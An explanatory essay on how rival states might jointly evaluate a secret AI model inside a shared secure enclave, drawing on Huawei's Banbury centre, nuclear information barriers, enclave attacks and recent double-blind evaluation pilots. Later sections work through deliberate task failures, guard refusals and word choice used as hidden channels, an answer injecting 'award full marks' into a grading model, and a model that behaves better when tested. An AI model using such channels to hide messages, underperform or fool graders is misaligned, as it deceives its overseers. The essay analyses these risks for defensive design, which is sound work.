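The best-documented case of one state examining code from another is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, wanted to keep supplying British phone networks, and the British government wanted to know whether the equipment was safe. They agreed on a laboratory that Huawei would own but whose priorities British intelligence officials would approve.

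The access rules balanced the security concerns of Britain and Huawei. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort while they waited for clearance, typically for six months, and one failed the vetting and had to leave. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams approved it for sensitive work and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all the company's source code.

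The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and in 2020 the board again reported that the auditors had no major concerns (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). The members agreed the 2019 and 2021 reports unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted some harsh findings about the company.

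The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year, along with three studies of whole networks. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it did.

The evaluators found poor engineering. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* reports, for example, that Huawei's code contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and fix every affected copy. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had made "no material progress" on problems raised the year before. The Board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

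Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) emphasised another finding, that the NCSC did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. This mattered for the company's reputation but could not settle whether the code was secure. A programmer who wants to leave a way in can disguise it as an ordinary mistake, which is harder to spot in code with many genuine ones. Attackers can also exploit the genuine mistakes.

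The centre also struggled to show that the code it had read was the code British operators were running. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the binary that a machine executes. Compiling the same source twice often produces different binaries, because compilers may insert the date, folder names or random identifiers. If the evaluators compile the reviewed source and get a different binary from the shipped one, they can't easily tell whether the difference is harmless or a trap door.

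DatacenterDynamics quotes an earlier report in which the oversight board of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) gave only limited assurance because nobody could trace the code from the reviewed source to the programs in use. The centre had identified four products with faulty build processes. Huawei had corrected one, but operators had not yet installed the corrected version. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* says that work on this problem progressed as expected during 2020, but concludes that the overall quality of Huawei's software did not improve that year.

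A shared enclave would have the same problem, because attestation reports the fingerprint of a binary. If the owner lets the evaluator's engineers read the source, both sides must be able to compile it and get exactly that fingerprint. Both sides must also examine the compiler, since a doctored one can insert a trap door that appears nowhere in the source. The Multics evaluators described this trick in the 1970s.

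In July 2020 a government decision superseded the centre's work. IT World Canada reports that the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had already installed. The decision followed sanctions by a third country, the United States, and not the discovery of a trap door by the evaluators. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and the NCSC judged that, despite ten years of experience with the old products, it could no longer vouch for new ones built with replacement chips.

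The choice of what to examine was also disputed. The HCSEC Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC must be free to decide which products the centre analysed, but a contractual matter limited that freedom in practice during 2020. Two governments would have to agree on who makes this choice before any inspection began.

Huawei accepted intrusive inspection because it wanted to sell equipment, and Britain did not have to show China anything in return. In a shared enclave, inspection would have to go both ways. Banbury shows that a company from one state can hand over source code under supervised conditions for years, but also that dozens of skilled people with that access may still be able to give only limited assurance.

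### Measuring a warhead without revealing it

Nuclear inspectors have faced a problem much more like that of the shared enclave. Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads. The host state brings out a sealed container and declares that it holds one of its warheads. The inspector needs evidence that this is true. A radiation detector could provide it, but the same measurements would reveal how the warhead works.

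A Soviet-American experiment in July 1989 demonstrated both points. Soviet officials let American scientists place a gamma-ray detector near a nuclear cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The detector recorded a spectrum, a count of the gamma rays at each energy. The spectrum clearly showed the presence of uranium and plutonium, but it also contained information about the warhead's design that governments would not normally share.

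An information barrier is meant to deliver the evidence without revealing the secrets. The detector's electronics and a computer sit inside a closed, shielded box. The computer analyses the spectrum, and the only output is a green or red light. Like a cross-domain guard, the box acts as a filter, in this case one that passes only "yes" or "no".

Engineers developed two kinds of test. An attribute test compares properties of the object with thresholds both sides agreed on beforehand. For example, the box might check that the object contains plutonium, that it has less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, and that the plutonium weighs more than 2 kilograms. If the true mass is 3.4 kilograms, the inspector sees a green light and learns only that the mass exceeds 2 kilograms.

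The thresholds must stay fixed. If the inspector could choose a new mass threshold for each measurement, ten measurements would distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ranges, enough to narrow a mass between 0 and 8 kilograms to a range of about 8 grams. An AI evaluator with unlimited pass-or-fail queries could work out an owner's secrets in the same way.

A template test compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Two American laboratories built early examples. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia, used a fairly coarse gamma-ray detector. Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), from Brookhaven, used a more precise detector and a simple computer with no permanent storage, so switching it off erased the measurements. Unlike an attribute test, a template test can recognise a particular type of warhead. But the inspector has to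 be sure that the reference warhead was genuine, and somebody has to store its secret measurements without letting the host alter them or the inspector read them.

The United States and Russia worked mainly on attribute tests. From 1996 to 2002 they studied the question with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the Trilateral Initiative. The IAEA would have done the inspecting, but a treaty forbids both countries to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them, so they had to hide warhead designs from the IAEA's international staff as carefully as from each other.

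In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos measured a component from a real American weapon as a demonstration for a Russian delegation. They displayed the results for six attributes, including the mass, age and symmetry of the component's plutonium, without revealing the measurements. Nine years later, in the closed city of Sarov, Russian engineers showed American visitors a system they had built with technical and financial support from the American laboratories. It tested for plutonium, its isotopes and its mass, and the engineers ran it on plutonium samples instead of weapon parts.

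Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them worked on this problem together. They jointly designed an information barrier from simple, inexpensive parts. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, and a cobalt source stood in for the plutonium in a mock weapon. Because the two countries were allies, the exercise was a better test of the procedures than of how distrust between rivals would affect them.

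### Certification and authentication

All these projects had to deal with a host and an inspector who want different things from the device. The host requires certification, a term with a narrower meaning in arms control than in the Common Criteria. The host certifies a device once it is satisfied that nothing secret can leak from it. The inspector requires authentication, which means establishing that the light correctly indicates what is in the container.

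Each requirement gets in the way of the other:

| Step | What the host wants | What the inspector wants |
|---|---|---|
| Building the box | To build it, so that it contains no hidden transmitter | To build it, so that it contains no hidden switch |
| Before the measurement | Time alone with the box, to search it | To keep the box in sight, so that nobody can alter it |
| During the measurement | An output of a single light | The full data, to see whether the light is right |
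| After the measurement | To keep the box, or destroy it | To take the box home and examine it |

The Russian system addressed part of the conflict with two modes. In open mode, the inspector could present an unclassified sample and see the full measurements. In secure mode, the box showed only the lights. If the box measured several known samples correctly in open mode, the inspector had some reason to trust the lights. But a dishonest host could build a box that measures correctly in open mode and always shows green in secure mode. The inspector can test for that by presenting objects that should fail. The host could then add a hidden trigger, such as a particular pattern of radiation from the container, that makes the box show green only when the host needs it.

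This is the hardware equivalent of an AI model that behaves better when it detects a test. Testing can't rule out a trigger that the tester doesn't know about, so the inspector has to examine the inside of the box. In ordinary electronics that includes the chips, which nobody can examine completely without destroying them.

No electronic information barrier has won full acceptance from both a host and a rival inspector for use on real warheads. In both the American and Russian demonstrations, the host built the equipment, and the visitors never got to examine it as thoroughly as authentication would require. No treaty has forced the two governments to decide how much authentication would be enough. American and Russian arms agreements mainly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors could count without measuring a warhead's design. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed inspectors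 to use neutron detectors, but only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

The record therefore shows that engineers can build a box that a host will certify. The two states stopped working on authentication before they had seriously tried to finish it, so the record doesn't show that it is impossible.

Some researchers concluded that secrets should never enter the electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed such a template test in 2014. Suppose a beam of neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a particular detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 counts beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host loads every other detector so that it would also reach 1,000. The inspector can read the detectors freely, because a genuine warhead produces the same totals whatever its design. If the object is a fake,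 some totals will be wrong. To stop the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which loaded set to use on the object under inspection and which to use on the trusted reference.

In an AI evaluation, each government would be host and inspector at once, because the weights and the test questions are both secret. Each would therefore need to certify and authenticate the same machine.

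### Inspecting one simple device together

Under the British and Norwegian approach, both sides design a device together and keep it simple enough for both to understand. Their engineers then check the finished device against the design, seal it and guard it jointly until it is used. This gives both governments the same evidence, and either can object to a part before it goes in.

In 2019, Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an extremely simple processor, the 6502, which dates from the 1970s and powered the Apple II home computer. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and they are large enough to see under an optical microscope. The companies that made the surviving chips also had no reason to sabotage a warhead inspection that would take place decades later.

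Joint inspection would not work for the processor that holds the weights. A chip that runs a large AI model has tens of billions of transistors, too many for people to check one by one. Even looking at each transistor might not be enough. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing the doping of a few transistors, without altering the visible layout of the metal and other layers. Joint inspection could still cover a small comparison device or a one-way link.

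### Choosing at random among identical copies

An inspector can destroy a device while examining it if there are others like it. One side supplies several copies, and the other chooses at random which to take apart and which to use. A supplier who wanted to cheat would have to doctor a copy before knowing whether it would be taken apart or used.

The United States and the Soviet Union adopted a version of this in 1990 for measuring underground nuclear tests. The side measuring the explosion delivered two identical sets of equipment. The host, which conducted the test, chose which set to use and could examine the other. This protected the host against hidden sensors. If the host supplies the equipment instead, it can offer the inspector the same choice.

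Suppose the owner supplies ten copies of a device. The evaluator takes five apart and picks one of the remaining five for use, choosing at random each time. If the evaluator can recognise a doctored copy after taking it apart, the owner's prospects are these:

| Doctored copies | Evaluator finds one | Evaluator unknowingly uses one | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
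| 3 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |

The owner's best option is to doctor a single copy, and even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. A government that cares about its reputation might not take that risk.

Random selection is good at exposing tampering with individual machines, but it depends on the evaluator recognising a doctored copy. If the design contains a trap door, every copy has it, and comparing them shows only that they match. The same is true if the manufacturer altered all ten chips in a way the evaluator's microscopes can't detect. The owner's chance of success is then 100 percent, however many copies the evaluator takes apart.

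Once the Department of Defense has approved a guard, a unit may install copies on easier terms if it proves that the hardware, software and configuration are identical, for instance by cloning the disks from a master copy. That is adequate when the people making the clones are on the same side as the people relying on them.

### Separate devices that must agree

The third possibility is for each government to bring its own device, built at home from its own parts. Both devices receive the same input, and the two sides accept a result only if the answers match. Each side can rely on its own device and doesn't have to trust the other's chips, because a false result would be accepted only if both devices produced it.

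This protects the truth of a result much better than the secrecy of the input. Both devices have to see the input, and a leak needs only one dishonest device. Take two devices from different makers, and suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that both are, which a false answer would require, is 1 percent. The chance that at least one is, which is enough for a leak, is

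1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19,

or 19 percent. Between rivals the second figure could be much higher, because the owner has to assume that the evaluator's device was built to steal the weights. The owner could keep that device in a sealed room on its own territory and control everything that comes out. But then the evaluator has to worry about what the owner does to the device in that room, and the conflict between certification and authentication returns.

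Disagreements between the two devices are also hard to resolve. Either government can block an unwelcome result by making its device give a different answer, and then blame a fault. A mismatch doesn't reveal whether it came from cheating or a random hardware error, as Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a proposal to use cross-checked computers in an AI agreement. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and how much each must disclose in the process. A third device could break the tie, but whoever built it would decide every disputed result.

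## How would these designs work inside a shared enclave, and where do they stop helping?

Even if two governments each build their own devices, they still have to bring the model and the tests together somewhere. Military practice suggests a way to do that on one machine, using a separation kernel to confine each side's program and guards to control what leaves. The design below is a hypothetical illustration.

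### An illustrative design

Suppose the evaluator has a test of 500 tasks, and the two governments have agreed that only the model's score may leave the enclave. The kernel divides the machine into six partitions:

- The serving partition holds the owner's serving code and weights. It also controls the accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic.
- The harness partition holds the evaluator's harness and the secret tasks.
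- The relay carries questions to the serving code and answers back to the harness.
- The gate holds each result until both sides have approved it.
- Two guards, one from each government, decide whether to approve.

The weights and the tasks enter through two data diodes, one from each side, so loading them opens no path out. After that, the configuration permits only these flows:

| From | To | What may pass |
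|---|---|---|
| Harness | Relay, then serving code | One question at a time |
| Serving code | Relay, then harness | One answer to each question |
| Harness | Gate | One result at the end of each run |
| Gate | Both guards | A copy of the result |
| Each guard | Gate | Yes or no |
| Gate | Both governments | The result if both guards said yes, otherwise a notice of refusal |

The serving code can reach only the relay, so it can't write the questions to a log for its owner to read later. A guard can't add extra data to a result, because it works on a copy and returns a single word. The relay accepts only plain text up to a fixed length, which protects both programs from malformed files. The gate publishes at a fixed time after each run, so neither the harness nor a guard can send a signal by delaying its output.

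Neither government has to read the other's secret code, but each has a good deal to check:

| Part | Who supplies it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code | Owner | Its only channel out leads to the relay |
| Harness | Evaluator | Its only channels out lead to the relay and the gate |
| Guards | One from each side | They receive only results and return only yes or no |
| Relay and gate | Both sides together | Every line does what both sides' engineers think it does |
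| Kernel and configuration | A supplier that both sides accept | The kernel enforces the configuration, which matches the list of flows |
| Processor and accelerator | Chip companies | They work as described, which neither side can fully check |

Before sending anything in, each side uses attestation to check the kernel, configuration, relay and gate against copies that its own engineers compiled. The evaluator also wants to know whether the owner has loaded the model it really uses. If the owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights beforehand, attestation can confirm that the enclave loaded those weights, but not that the owner uses them elsewhere.

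When the session ends, both sides want evidence that no secrets remain in the machine. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes one method. The inspectors fill the memory with random data, then demand random samples of it faster than the machine could fetch them from elsewhere. A machine that had kept a secret would not have room for all the random data. The process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of linked servers, and hours for their solid-state drives.

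### How much can a score carry?

Each result has two fields, a run number and a score. The guards check that the run number is next in order and that the score is one of the permitted values, so only the score could carry a hidden message.

Both sides' programs can influence the score. The harness calculates it and could report any permitted number, and the serving code can lower it by giving wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the model can solve all 500 tasks, and the enclave publishes a pass or fail for each. The serving code can then encode 500 bits by choosing which tasks to fail. That is enough to leak 62 characters of a secret question to the model's owner through the published results.

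As with the fuel order, a choice among N permitted values carries up to log₂(N) bits:

| What leaves after each run | Possible values | Bits per run | Runs needed to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on each of 500 tasks | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 | 1 |
| Number of tasks passed | 501 | 8.97 | 29 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5% | 21 | 4.39 | 59 |
| Pass or fail on the whole test | 2 | 1 | 256 |

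Rounding cuts the leak from 500 bits a run to fewer than five. But suppose a hostile harness has picked up the key to the owner's weights through a timing channel, and the evaluator may repeat the test as often as it likes. After 59 runs, the rounded scores can carry

59 × 4.39 ≈ 259 bits,

which is enough for the whole key. If the evaluator recorded the encrypted weights on their way into the enclave, it can now read them.

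The governments therefore need to limit the total over all runs. Twelve runs carry at most 53 bits, which would leave 203 bits of the key, far too many to guess. This limit is easier to enforce than one on timing channels, because engineers can list all 21 possible scores in advance and the gate can count the runs. With a timing channel, engineers can only estimate how fast it might carry data, and a new technique may prove the estimate wrong.

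For multiple-choice tasks, the two sides could also move the scoring from the harness to a small program that both had examined. The harness would give this program the correct answers before sending the first question. The harness could then no longer report an arbitrary score, although it could still raise or lower the score by sending easier or harder questions.

### A refusal is also a message

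A guard that can approve or refuse each result can send up to one bit per decision. If the gate has 100 results to publish and a guard may refuse any of them, the pattern of refusals can carry 100 bits, even though the guard can't change the scores. Cankaya warns of the same problem with computers that must agree before they release anything. A dishonest computer can deliberately produce a wrong answer, and each such fault can leak one bit. The proposed remedy is a budget for faults, with an investigation if either side exceeds it.

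A budget makes a large difference. If the governments tolerate at most three refusals in 100 results, the number of possible patterns is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751,

and the choice among them carries about 17 bits instead of 100. Accidents will use up part of any budget, so the engineers would first have to measure how often an honest system fails.

The harm those bits can do depends on what information the guard can access. In the illustrative design, the guards receive only scores that both governments are about to receive anyway, so a refusal can reveal something more valuable only if the guard has obtained it through the shared hardware. A guard that reads the model's answers before approving or refusing a release would have access to much more information, so each refusal would warrant correspondingly more suspicion.

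The owner could also use its guard to block every score that suggests the model is dangerous, just as it could with a separate device. To prevent this, the two governments can agree on a short list of reasons for refusing a result, such as a wrong run number or a score outside the permitted values. Each side still writes its own guard, because it trusts its own programmers, but both guards apply the same published rules. If only one guard refuses a result, either it has failed or someone has cheated, and investigators can apply the rules by hand to see which guard was right.

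### Free text inside the enclave

The relay has a much harder job than the gate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one can carry up to log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A test that produces a million tokens of answers can therefore carry up to

1,000,000 × 16.6 / 8 ≈ 2.1 million bytes.

That is about 2 megabytes, more than six times the size of the 1,000 test questions in the earlier example. A 256-bit key would fit in 16 tokens.

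Text that used the full capacity would look like gibberish, and the relay could reject it. A program could avoid this by hiding much less in each answer. If it chose between two equally good words once every 20 tokens, a million tokens would still carry 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes, and every answer would read normally. The relay can't remove the hidden data unless it can determine which word the model would otherwise have produced. A search for forbidden terms, already a weak check in an ordinary guard, would find nothing.

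Text can carry an attack on the program that reads it, as well as hidden data. Evaluators often use a second language model to mark long answers, and an answer might contain instructions for that model, such as an order to award full marks. An answer could also exploit an ordinary flaw in the harness and give the serving code control of the score. In the other direction, a hostile question could take over the serving code and make it put the key to the weights in its next answer.

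The safest assumption is therefore that each program may learn whatever the other knows. Levin and colleagues' rule about circular flows leads to the same conclusion, because the relay controls the form of the messages but not their meaning. The dependable limit is at the exit, which releases at most 4.39 bits after each run.

The evaluator can narrow the inner channel by asking only multiple-choice questions. With four options, 500 answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. But this kind of test can't show whether a model can write working attack software or plan a long project, and a government may care most about such abilities. Guards work well when both sides can list every permitted message, which they can't do if the test needs the model to write freely.

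### Where the comparison with military systems fails

A defence agency that finds a flaw in its own guard wants to repair it, but a government that finds a flaw in the shared kernel could instead say nothing and exploit it. Most kernel flaws would endanger both sides' secrets, so each government has some reason to report them. But a government that believes its rival has missed a flaw may prefer to keep it secret. A review by two hostile teams can therefore be less useful than one by two friendly teams of the same skill.

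The hardware is also a poor match. The processors in the military examples were simple, or at least fixed. In the illustrative design, the accelerator belongs permanently to the serving partition, just as each device in Britain's SUE kernel belonged permanently to one partition. This prevents the harness from reaching the accelerator, but only if the hardware that confines the accelerator's memory access works correctly. An evaluator who uses a large model to mark the answers also needs an accelerator, so the two sides must share one or add another.

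Models also change faster than anyone can certify a system. The illustrative design helps a little because it treats the serving code as hostile from the start, so the owner can replace its code and weights without a new examination of the kernel, the relay or the gate. But the platform beneath them changes too. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is moving from SGX, its older enclave technology, to a newer one called TDX. Evidence about SGX machines will not automatically apply to their replacements.

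### Whoever holds the machine

Whichever side controls the building that houses the machine can open its case. The American kernel profile assumed that the customer would protect the hardware, and chip companies make a similar assumption about enclaves. They don't promise that their products will withstand someone who attaches equipment to the circuit board.

In October 2025 researchers showed that cheap equipment could be used to defeat the newest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker needs control of the operating system and a few minutes with the hardware, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). SC Media reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from the Intel and AMD systems, and that stolen attestation keys, which let a thief forge attestations, could also be used to breach the protection on Nvidia's accelerators.

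The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD said it had no plans to issue a fix because its technology does not cover physical attacks, and that Intel took the same position. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. The companies' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, since a large cloud provider has locked buildings and a reputation to lose. It suits two rival states much less well, because one of them may own the building and want the other's secrets.

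Researchers found more weaknesses in 2026, and they differ in how easily anyone can repair them:

- In April, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let the operator of an AMD server read an enclave's memory and forge attestations without touching the hardware. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
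- In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. Attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none of them prevented the attack.
- In September, another team disclosed a physical attack that could take full control of a protected system on Intel's TDX. There is no simple software patch, and both Intel and AMD again said that physical access is outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

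Some companies that depend on enclaves acknowledge the problem. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* makes its privacy claims "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs" (TEE is another name for an enclave). Outside reviews often don't cover the underlying platform. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google service that runs AI models in protected hardware, but the review excluded the AMD-based platform beneath it.

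Rivals would therefore have to guard the machine together from the day they chose it. With both sides' inspectors in the room, the owner and the evaluator could also load their data over short cables that everyone can see. That would avoid the diversion problem, because no network would lie between them and the enclave, but it would not protect them from a chip altered before delivery.

### What companies have tried

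Companies have begun to run evaluations in enclaves, though with partners who trust one another much more than rival states would. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, rehearsed such an evaluation with staff from the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old public model, took the place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a set of biology questions took the place of the institute's secret tests.

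The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither party. The evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, or about 4 percent of the total. People spent the rest proposing, reading and approving the computation. The partners deferred the question of whether the timing of traffic between many linked accelerators could reveal details of a model.

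The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on 27 August. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model released the previous year. AVERI, a non-profit that studies how to audit AI companies, tested it with unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

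The purpose was to keep test questions out of future training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong signs of such contamination in about half of 31 models. Their procedure has five main steps:

1. One party rents the enclave. The only extra power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties request an attestation and compare it with the software they expect.
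3. Each party uploads its code and secret data. It may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party the two sides have chosen.

The approved list plays the part of a partition's missing channels. A separation kernel lets hidden code do what it likes inside a partition and blocks its routes out, while this method limits what the hidden code may do in the first place. Either can work, but the list has to cover every function the model uses. That proved too much for the pilot, as the technical report openly admits:

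| | What the method requires | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's code | Visible, or limited to approved functions | Some of Google's proprietary code was neither |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint | The source is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because they include private signing keys |
| Attestation | Each party verifies it independently | Google's services signed and verified the report |
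| Host | Unlikely to conspire with the chip maker | Google, which also owned the model |

AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. This is probably true, since Google had little to gain from cheating in a public demonstration and a lot to lose. But part of the evidence is Google's assurances about its own code. The 2024 rehearsal spread trust across more companies by using Microsoft's cloud and attestation services from Microsoft and Nvidia.

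The pilot also let free text leave the enclave. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand. This posed little risk to Google, because any paying customer can read the same model's answers. A state testing a military model would want tighter limits on output, something like the gate and its 21 permitted scores. The published procedure includes no such guard, and the parties approve the code only once, before it runs.

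The pilot clearly protects against accidents better than a contract that forbids the owner to keep the prompts. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5 percent and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. They expect larger models to need many linked enclaves, which would give both sides a larger system to check.

### Computers that only one side has to trust

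Cankaya rejects enclaves as a foundation for agreements between rival states, and recommends that researchers stop trying to make advanced chips that both sides can trust. Cankaya bases this partly on the record of nuclear information barriers and partly on the concern that chip makers may not be able to protect their products from a foreign intelligence service or refuse their own government.

The working paper has a larger goal than a single test. It proposes a way to check what a rival's data centres are computing, using equipment that engineers could add to existing machines. In the terms used here, it would work like this:

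1. Simple devices on the owner's network cables compute fingerprints of all the traffic. Only the fingerprints go to the evaluator, and the owner keeps the data.
2. The evaluator later picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must bring the matching data to a sealed room in its own facility.
3. The room contains at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers. The owner trusts one group, the evaluator trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
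4. Optical splitters give every group the same input, and each group repeats the owner's computation and checks it against the agreed rules.
5. A verdict leaves the room only if the groups agree.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, the diodes and the walls, but they don't have to trust any of the chips. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

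The exit has an extra stage because the evaluator's computer might hide a signal in the colour or timing of its light. The owner's equipment converts each outgoing message into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, then sends it at a time the owner chooses. This removes the hidden signal but would let the owner alter the message, so another splitter returns a copy to the evaluator's computer, which compares it with the original.

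Repeating a large model's work requires fast accelerators, which nobody can fully check. Each side would therefore pair a small computer that it trusts with a fast one that it doesn't. The small computer would send the fast one the inputs but not the owner's claimed output, then compare that output with the fast computer's result. Without the claimed output to copy, the fast computer can reliably match it only by doing the calculation. For an exact match, the owner must also record details such as how many requests the accelerator handled together, because these affect the rounding.

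Repetition would solve one problem that the illustrative design can't. If the serving code secretly uses a better-behaved model for some answers, the repeated calculation will not match. Suppose it does this for 1 percent of the answers, and the computers recheck 300 at random. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The same comparison would expose hidden codes in the choice of words, as long as the recorded settings determine every word.

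The plan has serious gaps, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to correct. Some of the parts do not exist yet, such as a fixed-circuit chip that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The paper also leaves open how to install and power the computers securely. These questions matter because the evaluator's own computer would sit in the room and work on the owner's weights in readable form, where even a few leaked bits could be harmful. The room would need much stricter shielding than the rest of the data centre, although it might be as small as three racks of equipment.

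The plan also protects the owner's secrets better than the evaluator's, because the owner's computers receive the same inputs as the others and stand in the owner's building. An evaluator who brought secret test questions into the room would need equally strict protection from the owner, which the paper doesn't work out.

### Enclave or separate computers?

Trask and colleagues accept that the user has to trust the chip maker, and give two reasons why this is tolerable. First, the lowest layers of code are the same for every customer, so an operator can't use them against a particular victim. Second, the host would have to conspire with the chip maker to break the protection. Both are good arguments when the user is a company renting a machine from a reputable cloud provider.

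They are much weaker between states. A government could alter the one machine it delivers to its rival, or keep a flaw that affects every customer and use it only once. The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 also undermine the claim about conspiracy, because the researchers didn't need help from Intel or AMD. The 2026 pilot used Intel's TDX and an Nvidia accelerator, the same kinds of protection that the 2025 attack threatened. Nothing suggests that Google attacked its own machine, but AVERI relied on Google's restraint as well as the hardware.

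The case against MIRI's plan is mostly practical. The enclave method has already handled a real model and real secret prompts on hardware that anyone can rent, while MIRI's plan so far consists of a design and related experiments. The plan would need guards, inspectors and sealed rooms, and each government would have to let the other's computer process its most valuable data. A state that refuses will get no evaluation.

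The two approaches can also be combined, most easily at the exit. In the illustrative design, both guards run on the shared processor, so a single flaw in the chip could defeat both. But a guard that checks a run number and one of 21 scores needs very little computing power, so each government could build its own as a separate box, using its own parts, and connect it outside the enclave. Optical splitters would give both boxes the same result, and a simple switch that both sides had inspected would release it only if both boxes approved. A compromised chip could still falsify the score or hide a few bits in it, but it could no longer send anything that either box rejected.
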